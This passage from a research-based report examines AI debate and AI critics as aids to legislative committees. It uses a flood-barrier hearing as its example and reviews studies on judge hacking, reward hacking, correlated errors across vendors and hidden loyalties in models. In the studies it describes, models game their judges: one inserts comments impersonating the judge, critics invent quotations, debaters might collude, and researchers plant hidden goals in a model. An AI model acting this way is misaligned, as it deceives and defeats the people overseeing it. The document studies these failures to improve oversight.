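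After giving their verdicts, 30% of judges correctly said which side was biased, and 11% identified the device. Those who identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting a device may protect people from it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each story had the same first speaker in all its versions. With only four stories, the stronger case may have come first more often by chance. Earlier work by some of the science study's researchers found an advantage for the second speaker instead, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn at the same time. A moderator could easily do the same.

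### Judges who have already seen the AI's answer

In the flood-barrier hearing, the members would have the 200-page analysis before the debate, so they would already know an AI system's answer. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in much the same position. Over several weeks, they gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI help, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time.

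Half of the participants also received research questions, written by the model, to help them check its answer. These participants were 73% accurate, and the others were 74% accurate. Anyone who believed every answer without doing any research would have been 75% accurate.

The research also made participants more confident in the model's answer when that answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. When the model's answer was wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. A committee that asks an AI adviser how to check the adviser's analysis may get similarly limited help.

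An earlier trial by the same team came closer to a debate. After chatting with GPT-3.5, 192 people answered four questions each, and half also read a short argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The arguments included no rebuttals, so the trial provides little evidence about a full hearing. Recchia also co-wrote a separate paper on free-form debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

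Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up right sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Those who sent none were the most accurate. This might only mean that people talk longer about hard questions, but it also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and trusting the chatbot when you don't. That strategy gives officials no protection on questions they can't answer themselves.

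### Judge hacking

Devices such as jargon help whichever debater uses them, but a liar may gain more from an error that judges predictably make on a particular kind of claim. Researchers call exploiting such errors "judge hacking". Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that judge hacking could let a dishonest debater win even under the rules that make honesty the best strategy in theory. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a 2026 talk given while he was at the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris says the danger comes from debaters' ability to steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

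The count of flooded houses shows how this would work. The true total was 400 and the liar claimed 430. Suppose the official who does the counting is accurate in seven of the eight streets but always mistakes 30 garages in street 3 for houses. A liar who knows this gives true figures for the other seven streets and adds its 30 extra houses to street 3. The opponent correctly traces the error to street 3 and asks for a count, but the official confirms the false figure. The liar needs only one street where the official miscounts, because the liar decides which street's figure to falsify and therefore which street the official will be asked to count.

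Sending more officials, like taking a vote, helps if their mistakes are random and each of them is right more often than not. But if an argument fools each of nine committee members 60% of the time, it fools a majority 73% of the time, even when their mistakes are independent, so the committee does worse by voting than a single member would alone. In street 3, where every official mistakes the garages for houses, nine counts all give the same wrong answer. For this reason, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats random noise, which repeated questions can average out, separately from systematic error.

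Most real panels fall somewhere between independent errors and identical ones. If *K* judges each err with probability *e*, and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the panel's average error is

*e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*,

a formula that *SLMJury* (2026) applies to AI judges. When *r* is 0, nine judges cut the variance to a ninth. When *r* is 1, they don't cut it at all. At a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth about two independent ones, which is close to what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured for a panel of nine language models. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%.

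Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use, so their study doesn't show that AI systems would find such weaknesses unprompted, but training can lead them to do so. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that a model trained to win a judge's approval learns to fool an AI judge into approving wrong answers, and that adding an opponent reduces the problem. The judge's written instructions included "Ignore persuasive language". Nobody has trained debaters this way against legislators, who couldn't supply the thousands of verdicts needed, but a vendor could train debaters against models that imitate legislators.

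### Whether an equally able opponent cancels the effect

In larger studies of persuasion, people usually talk to a single AI system with no opponent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques in some conversations and gave it only a hidden goal in others. It could change what people believed and did. But the frequency of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much people changed, so a debate moderator couldn't judge the harm by counting the techniques.

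Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that answers with more factual claims persuaded people more, while tailoring the message or using a larger model mattered less. But an answer can contain many factual claims and still be inaccurate. "Storm damage has risen 38% since 1990" sounds informative whether or not it is true, and a committee that can't check the figure may reward the advocate who offers the most figures.

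A truthful system can also be very persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists and to stay truthful. Among participants who had read nothing beforehand about political bias in ChatGPT, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a 0-to-4 scale after three rounds, and about a third abandoned it.

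None of this shows what happens when two such systems face each other. Even the study by Liu and colleagues, whose judges read debates, doesn't show it, because the researchers rewrote one side to use a device and left the other side's turns unchanged. The opponent therefore answered the underlying case but never the device. A live opponent could point out that a paragraph of legal terms means only that the door was unlocked, or use jargon of its own. If both sides use the same device equally well, their effects on the judge should roughly cancel out. This is consistent with the experiment by Khan and colleagues described earlier, in which AI judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive.

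Cancelling seems much less likely when the judge's own error favours one answer. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in a barrier's fifty-year life, but many people would take "once-in-a-century" to mean that the danger is remote. The advocate for "no" only has to repeat the phrase, while the advocate for "yes" has to explain the calculation. An able advocate could do that in two sentences, and most members would probably follow, but they might not follow a harder calculation. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge, which ends in a stalemate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a similar limit in AI judges, the weaker of which gained nothing from a critic because they didn't engage with its reasoning.

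An opponent can also discredit a truthful advocate. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, cut the persuasive effect by 28%. Warned participants wrote more and argued back harder, even though the AI system was arguing for the expert consensus. In a legislature, an advocate could similarly win votes by attacking the politics of its rival's vendor instead of answering the rival's argument. The warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

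### What might protect the judges

After reviewing their own judges' mistakes, Michael and colleagues suggest training judges as a remedy. Khan and colleagues trained their judges but didn't compare them with untrained ones, because their study was comparing procedures. The judges of the detective stories had a practice round with immediate feedback, and the devices still swayed them. More thorough training might work better, but none of these studies measured its effect.

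Liu and colleagues propose a checklist on which the judge assesses the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. They cite research on courtroom judges in support, but haven't tried the checklist in AI debates. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%, which makes the checklist look promising. But people who reason well may look to physical evidence without a checklist, and giving one to others wouldn't necessarily make them reason as well.

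Length limits are common in these experiments, but those with human judges didn't compare short limits with long ones, so they can't show how much protection a limit gives. A strict limit also makes it harder for an honest advocate to explain why a misleading claim is wrong. A rule requiring plain language should hinder honest advocates less, and a moderator could have a third AI system rewrite any jargon before members see it. None of the experiments tested such a rule.

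Officials would probably try fact-checking first, but it can backfire. In an experiment with AI models, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* found that letting the judge check a few facts raised the dishonest debater's success rate. One possible reason is that a dishonest debater can be accurate about whatever the judge can check, which leads the judge to trust its other claims. If so, the committee's staff should choose which claims to check, and the debaters shouldn't know in advance which ones were chosen.

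Recchia and colleagues note that the ideal judge would have no prior opinion and wouldn't know which answer the AI system favoured. A committee could partly meet this standard by hearing the debate before reading the recommendation. This approach too is untested, and would be hard to arrange once the analysis was public.

Voudouris proposes panels of differing judges, which is also the remedy with the most direct evidence. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting helped groups of people, and discussion helped mixed panels of AI models but not panels of identical ones. However, the debaters argued for assigned statements and didn't search for claims that would fool the panel, so the results describe ordinary debates and not the worst case. The judges also have to differ in the errors they tend to make, and choosing members from rival parties may not ensure this, since they may disagree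 about almost everything and still all underestimate how severe a flood will be.

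## Debate as a training method and debate as a consultation

Most of the experiments described so far instructed AI models to debate and then counted the judges' mistakes. Irving and colleagues, however, proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. During training, a judge decides thousands of debates, and the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model to make the winning behaviour more likely. In a consultation such as the flood-barrier hearing, the verdict guides a single decision and leaves the advocates unchanged.

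A judge can be good enough for training but not for a consultation. Suppose it picks the true answer in 60% of debates and its mistakes are random. An advocate that always argues for the truth wins 60% of the time, and one that always argues for a falsehood wins 40%. Over thousands of debates, this difference pushes a model that can choose its answer towards honesty, and the model may end up right far more often than the judge. But a committee that judges equally well would still get 40% of its decisions wrong.

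Consistent mistakes do more harm in training. If members tend to believe any figure with a decimal point, an advocate that has never faced them might still put its false damage estimate at "about 300 million" and gain nothing from this weakness. A model trained on thousands of verdicts from similar judges would probably learn to write "301.4 million". Random mistakes can also do harm in training. Lechner and colleagues proved that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers.

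### Which promises carry over to a hearing

Debate's central promise is that honesty is the best way to win. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only when the debaters have finished training against the judge. General-purpose models that a moderator hires for a hearing have never trained against the members who judge them. The models may well be honest, but that would be a result of their vendors' training rather than the rules of the hearing.

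Even in training, a reward for winning doesn't always teach honesty. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the opponent replies. After the weak argument, the judge believes whatever the opponent says. A first debater that picks at random has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If its opponent has a habit of agreeing, the debater then wins every round, never tries anything else and stays wrong. If the opponent always disagrees, the debater finds the right combination after one and a half losses on average. Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

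The promise that an opponent will find faults carries over better to a consultation, because it depends on the opponent's ability at the time. If the advocate for "no" notices that the storm records stop in 1990, it can tell the members without any training in debate. A moderator can also make advocates commit to precise claims, whatever their training.

Lies by the critic matter much more in a hearing than in training, because a committee hears the critic and may act on its lies. In a post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team explains that after training they keep only the first debater's opening answer. They want the critic to behave like a highly motivated defence lawyer, and they accept that it may lie, provided the first debater learns to answer correctly.

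The team adds that a debate informs the judge only if both systems try their hardest to win. Systems that already have goals could collude to fool the judge. For such systems, the team suggests training them for debate first and then sometimes running a full debate after deployment. A government could follow this advice by choosing advocates trained under rules like those of its hearings, although they would still have trained with different judges.

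### What debaters learned in training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make judges more accurate. The researchers trained a small model, with eight billion parameters, on debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. When they trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent, its accuracy didn't improve.

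Debaters and consultants learned different habits from training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with a different one (the correlation was 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what pleased one particular judge.

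Consultants that learn to please a judge in this way are reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Google DeepMind's August 2026 study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this directly. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's approval serves as the reward. The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

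Without an opponent, the judge's approval of the model's answers kept rising while their accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. By 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its answers, and later in nearly all. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers added a critic and trained it alongside the model, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

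| Source of the reward in training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap in accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. That gain is only two percentage points, and it comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse after its peak. Most policy questions have no answer key, so a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and doesn't know when to stop training.

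In early trials, the critic also hacked the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. One version of the critic's instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding lost it points. A moderator who tells a debate-trained advocate to be fair may have as little success.

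*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026). Accuracy in mathematics also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. Their model could already solve most of the problems before training, so the DeepMind experiment is probably the better test of whether debate helps a model learn. Together, the experiments suggest that debate training can improve a model's answers even while the debates become less informative. A vendor might therefore use debate training to produce a better adviser for officials to consult alone, but also end up with a critic that committees should not listen to.

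### Debate without training

A government that hires general-purpose models will be closer to the conditions of the experiments in which models weren't trained to debate. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested models that are now long outdated on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. AI judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, most judges also did better with debate than when they answered unaided. On other questions, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing over answering unaided. Three rounds of debate were no better than one.

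Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, an opponent argued for the answer the adviser rejected. Judges then became much better at spotting wrong choices but somewhat less willing to accept right ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy, and they were less accurate with it when the debaters had a text the judges could not see.

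Whether this trade is worth making depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose an opponent makes a committee 30 percentage points better at rejecting wrong advice and 10 points worse at accepting right advice. The committee then makes fewer mistakes only if the adviser is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the opponent is worth having if the adviser is wrong more than a tenth of the time.

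Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used newer models and a milder kind of opponent in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model solved a problem, and a critic, which was the same model, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were in programming and logic, and in June the team added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

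The table gives the judge's score out of 100 in four formats. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Problems and models (solver and critic / judge) | Solution only | Solution and solver's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
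| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

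The researchers count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate because the full debate beat the version in which the solver defended its own solution. The gains in plain accuracy in these five ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. In one of them, however, debate did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 in mathematics when it saw only the solution, 68.2 after the solver had defended it, and 74.6 after the full debate. The drop after the solver's defence is a reason for officials not to let an AI adviser argue at length for its own analysis when nobody is there to answer it.

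For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. Judges below a certain level of ability tended to summarise the claims instead. In a sample of correct verdicts on programming problems, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

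Stronger judges also relied heavily on the critic. In the three pairings with reported figures, judges succeeded 78% to 90% of the time when the critic was right and 47% to 56% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that was usually right. A committee could do the same without noticing, and it would then be only as reliable as the critic. The ability threshold may not apply to people, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges who knew little about the subject but did not help weaker AI models.

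### Whether one critique is enough

In the four pairings where a critique clearly helped, it raised the judge's score by 6.8 to 18.5 points compared with seeing the solution alone. The rebuttals that followed changed the score by less than two points in either direction. Extra advocacy wasn't a substitute for the critique, since having two independent advisers who each defended a solution didn't significantly help judges of programming problems.

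The 2024 training study by Arnesen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In one test, the judge read two separate cases, one for each answer, whose writers never saw each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a debate and 68% after hearing a single consultant. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. Most of the benefit of debate came from seeing a case for both answers.

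For the flood barrier, this suggests a simple procedure in which the committee gives the 200-page analysis to a second AI system, asks for the most serious fault it can find, and has staff check it. The system should also be free to report that it found none. One commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that such a critic isn't really a debater and that researchers need to test the adversarial version. Those tests matter for training future systems, but a committee may be better off with a critic that can agree with the analysis.

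Rebuttals may have added little because these critics were fairly honest. They were free to agree, had not been trained to win, and erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, so the solver had few false accusations to answer. By contrast, when the researchers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often accepted these claims. Giving the solver a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

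A committee that can't check a flood forecast is probably closer to the weakened judge. Some of the wrong verdicts in the study by Michael and colleagues also came before anyone could reply. The adviser should therefore have one chance to answer if the critic claims to have found a decisive fault, but not if the critic reports no fault, because a rebuttal would then only let the adviser praise its own work again.

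A critic may not need debate training to be useful. Gould and colleagues (2026), whom the DeepMind team cites, imitated training by generating many drafts and keeping the most successful. They found that a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic added little. In the DeepMind team's early trials, by contrast, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver brought no improvement over having no critic. But that solver had thousands of attempts to learn what an unchanging critic would miss, an opportunity that an adviser appearing before a committee once doesn't have.

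Before relying on a critic, a ministry could test it on old analyses whose faults are now known. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking in advance that the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors and that the judge will verify the critic's claims. The second check may be harder to pass. In a programming problem, the critic can offer an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can run it at once, but an objection to a storm model may take weeks to investigate.

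### Scoring advocates against outcomes

A general-purpose model gets no reward for being right at a hearing. A ministry could try to change this by recording each advocate's claims, comparing them with what later happens, and giving more work to vendors whose models are right more often. This would reward the vendor, which could then train its models to be more accurate.

The August 2026 study gives this some support, since training with the answer key produced the most accurate model. The researchers also used the key to train a critic in two ways, leaving the solver unchanged. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly stating whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. A ministry should therefore score an advocate on whether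 its statements are correct, regardless of whether the members believed them.

One way to reward honesty is to ask each advocate for the probability that the barrier will cost more than 100 million to build, and later score the answer with the squared-error rule behind the Brier score. An advocate that says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the cost does exceed 100 million and 0.64 if it doesn't. If 80% is its actual estimate, its expected penalty is 0.16. Claiming 90% would raise this to 0.17, and claiming certainty to 0.20, so it does best by reporting its actual estimate. It can do this even when the moderator has assigned it the other side of the argument. But if the members see the probabilities before they vote, an advocate that is also trying to win has a reason to distort them. The moderator could keep them sealed until after the vote, but then the members couldn't use them.

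Many of the most important claims will never be scored. If the committee rejects the barrier, nobody will learn whether it would have paid for itself, and if the town builds it, the answer may take fifty years. The ministry can score predictions about construction costs, completion dates and next winter's storms, but it needs many results to tell which advocate is more accurate. If one advocate is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the ministry would still have only an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference after about 150 separate questions each.

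Vendors would face a similar shortage of results to train on. When the DeepMind researchers used only a fifth of their training problems, the model trained on the answer key improved faster on those problems but did worse on new ones. A ministry could collect results faster by pooling them across departments, but an advocate that forecasts tax receipts well may still judge rare floods poorly.

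## How independent AI systems from different vendors are

A critic is useful only if it finds faults that the first adviser missed. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults, so a committee might choose opposing advisers from different vendors. Vendors train their models on partly different data and feedback, so the models should miss different faults. The vendors are also rivals, so each gains when its model exposes an error by the other's.

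### How often both advocates miss a fault

Suppose each advocate misses a serious fault in the flood analysis 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give it as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

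where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses. When the miss rates are equal, *r* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both advocates always miss the same faults. At 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

Out of 100 faults, the advocates would then both find 72 and both miss 12, and each would find 8 that the other missed. The second advocate would catch only 8 of the first one's 20 misses, while an independent one would catch 16. Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar rate when they compared the internal states of pairs of models, with the second model's disagreement exposing about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

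The correlation also affects what the committee can conclude when neither advocate finds a serious fault. Suppose 30% of analyses contain one, and advocates never report a fault that isn't there. If a single advocate checks an analysis and finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 8%. If two advocates find nothing, members who assume independence would estimate the chance at below 2%, but at a correlation of 0.5 it is about 5%.

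### How much a second vendor helps

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Sharing a vendor added only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models agreeing more often on wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, sharing a vendor mattered more than accuracy, but more accurate models still agreed more often on wrong answers.

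*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even though it compared each model only with models from other developers. This is awkward for a committee, which will want the most capable advocates.

Newer studies have measured how strongly errors correlate among related models, usually from one vendor, and among different ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave two sets of exam questions to 15 models that were current in June. In *SynthAVE* (2026), models checked product information for online shops. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better, and the related models were two near-copies that differed only in the random seed used in training. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models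 on true and false claims. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for advocates that each miss 20% of faults.

| Study | Correlation, related models | Correlation, different models | Both miss a fault (related / different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 12.5% / 11.4% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 10.4% / 10.1% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 12.5% / 9.4% |
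| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.24 | about 10% / 7.8% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, internal states | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% / 8.2% |

Changing vendors therefore lowers the share of faults that both advocates miss by at most about three percentage points. Using a better advocate could help more. If one of two related advocates missed only 10% of faults, the share that both miss would fall from 12.5% to 8.4%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.53.

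Answering exam questions is different from searching a long document for faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to the committee's task. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another vendor found 56.7%.

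This is the best evidence here for hiring a second vendor, but it has two weaknesses. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than one from a different vendor. A cheap model from another vendor did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song also warns that the same-model reviews are hard to verify because their records lack the raw output.

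### Why agreement is weak evidence

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 99.99%. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, so no choice of vendors would have given a judge the right answer to those problems.

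More often, at least one model has the right answer but the others outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A debate could do better than a vote here because a model that alone is right can explain why, but the judge still has to recognise the better argument. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates between different models were usually less accurate than the best model debating copies of itself, but more accurate than the worst model doing the same.

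AI systems from different vendors may be least independent when they make forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. Spiro cites other research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The measure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, since an event that surprises everyone counts as a shared error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if neither had thought about the questions. Still, if two AI advocates both overestimated the frequency of severe storms, neither would dispute the other's forecast before the committee.

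A moderator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect an error when both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

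If a ministry uses a third AI system to check a debate, that system may favour the advocate it most resembles, which makes it a less reliable check. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

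### When two models read a policy differently

Models from different vendors don't always agree, and their disagreements can be useful. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about a Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. All three first described it as a national security document. When the researchers gave them a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit mechanisms, while Grok still described it mainly as an export control.

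This difference would help an official, because she can check whether the rule contains audit provisions. If one advocate cited the page they were on, its opponent would have to explain why they didn't matter. But she would have to pick the right pair of vendors. DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese models, resembled Grok in dismissing whole aspects of a policy as irrelevant, so a debate between Grok and either of them might never mention the audits.

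Differences in emphasis are harder to use, because they don't show an official which weighting to adopt. The full study, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), scored policies from 0 to 100 on five aspects. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Grok 4.1 gave 100 for antitrust, 0 for industrial policy and about 4 for national security. The researchers' own model, calibrated with experts' help, gave 50, 39 and 43. Grok wasn't obviously wrong, since the act is mainly a competition law and many lawyers would be surprised to see national security score nearly as high as antitrust.

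Carvão and colleagues found the general pattern in a set of 91 policies and again in another 883 documents, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. They can't say how much of the pattern comes from training data, product design or hidden instructions, and an update could change it. An official with only two answers should first ask each model the same question several times, in different words. If the difference disappears, it was noise. If it persists and leads her to a passage she can check, she has learned something about the policy. If only a difference in emphasis persists, it may just reflect the vendors' choices.

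### Interests and loyalties that vendors share

Commercial rivalry helps less when the question affects all AI vendors alike. If the committee asks whether to license AI models, or whether to replace 2,000 caseworkers with AI agents, both vendors could gain from the same answer, and neither would have much reason to argue well against it. For such questions, the opposing advocate should probably be a person, or a model that an independent body runs.

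Rival vendors may also depend on the same government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The American executive also grants export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. Such companies can learn to anticipate what officials want without being told. In a hearing on a flood programme that the government favours, both vendors' models might understate its faults, which would be a serious problem for a legislature whose job is to scrutinise that government.

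A hidden loyalty is more deliberate. Someone trains a model to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests whenever it has the chance, and to behave normally otherwise. The Foundation describes an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. They found it only when they had access to the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model failed. A committee is therefore unlikely to expose a hidden loyalty by cross-examining the model.

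The committee may not need to expose a hidden loyalty, though. If a model exaggerates the benefits of a barrier that its favoured company would build, an opponent can challenge the exaggeration without knowing the motive. This works only if the opponent doesn't share the loyalty, which is a good reason to use a model from another vendor. The Foundation doesn't report finding such loyalties in any government system, but it wants an evaluator that answers to Congress to test for them.

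Governments have few vendors to choose from. Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools in the British Cabinet Office use models from American vendors. In June, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector depends on a few large technology suppliers and that the government is "worryingly comfortable" with this. Hiring a weaker domestic model as the second advocate would add variety, but Song's results suggest that a weak reviewer may offer little benefit beyond that.

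Products from different vendors may also be less independent than they appear. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two. A moderator should therefore ask which underlying model each product uses, and test both on old questions before relying on them as rivals.

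### Cooperation between advocates
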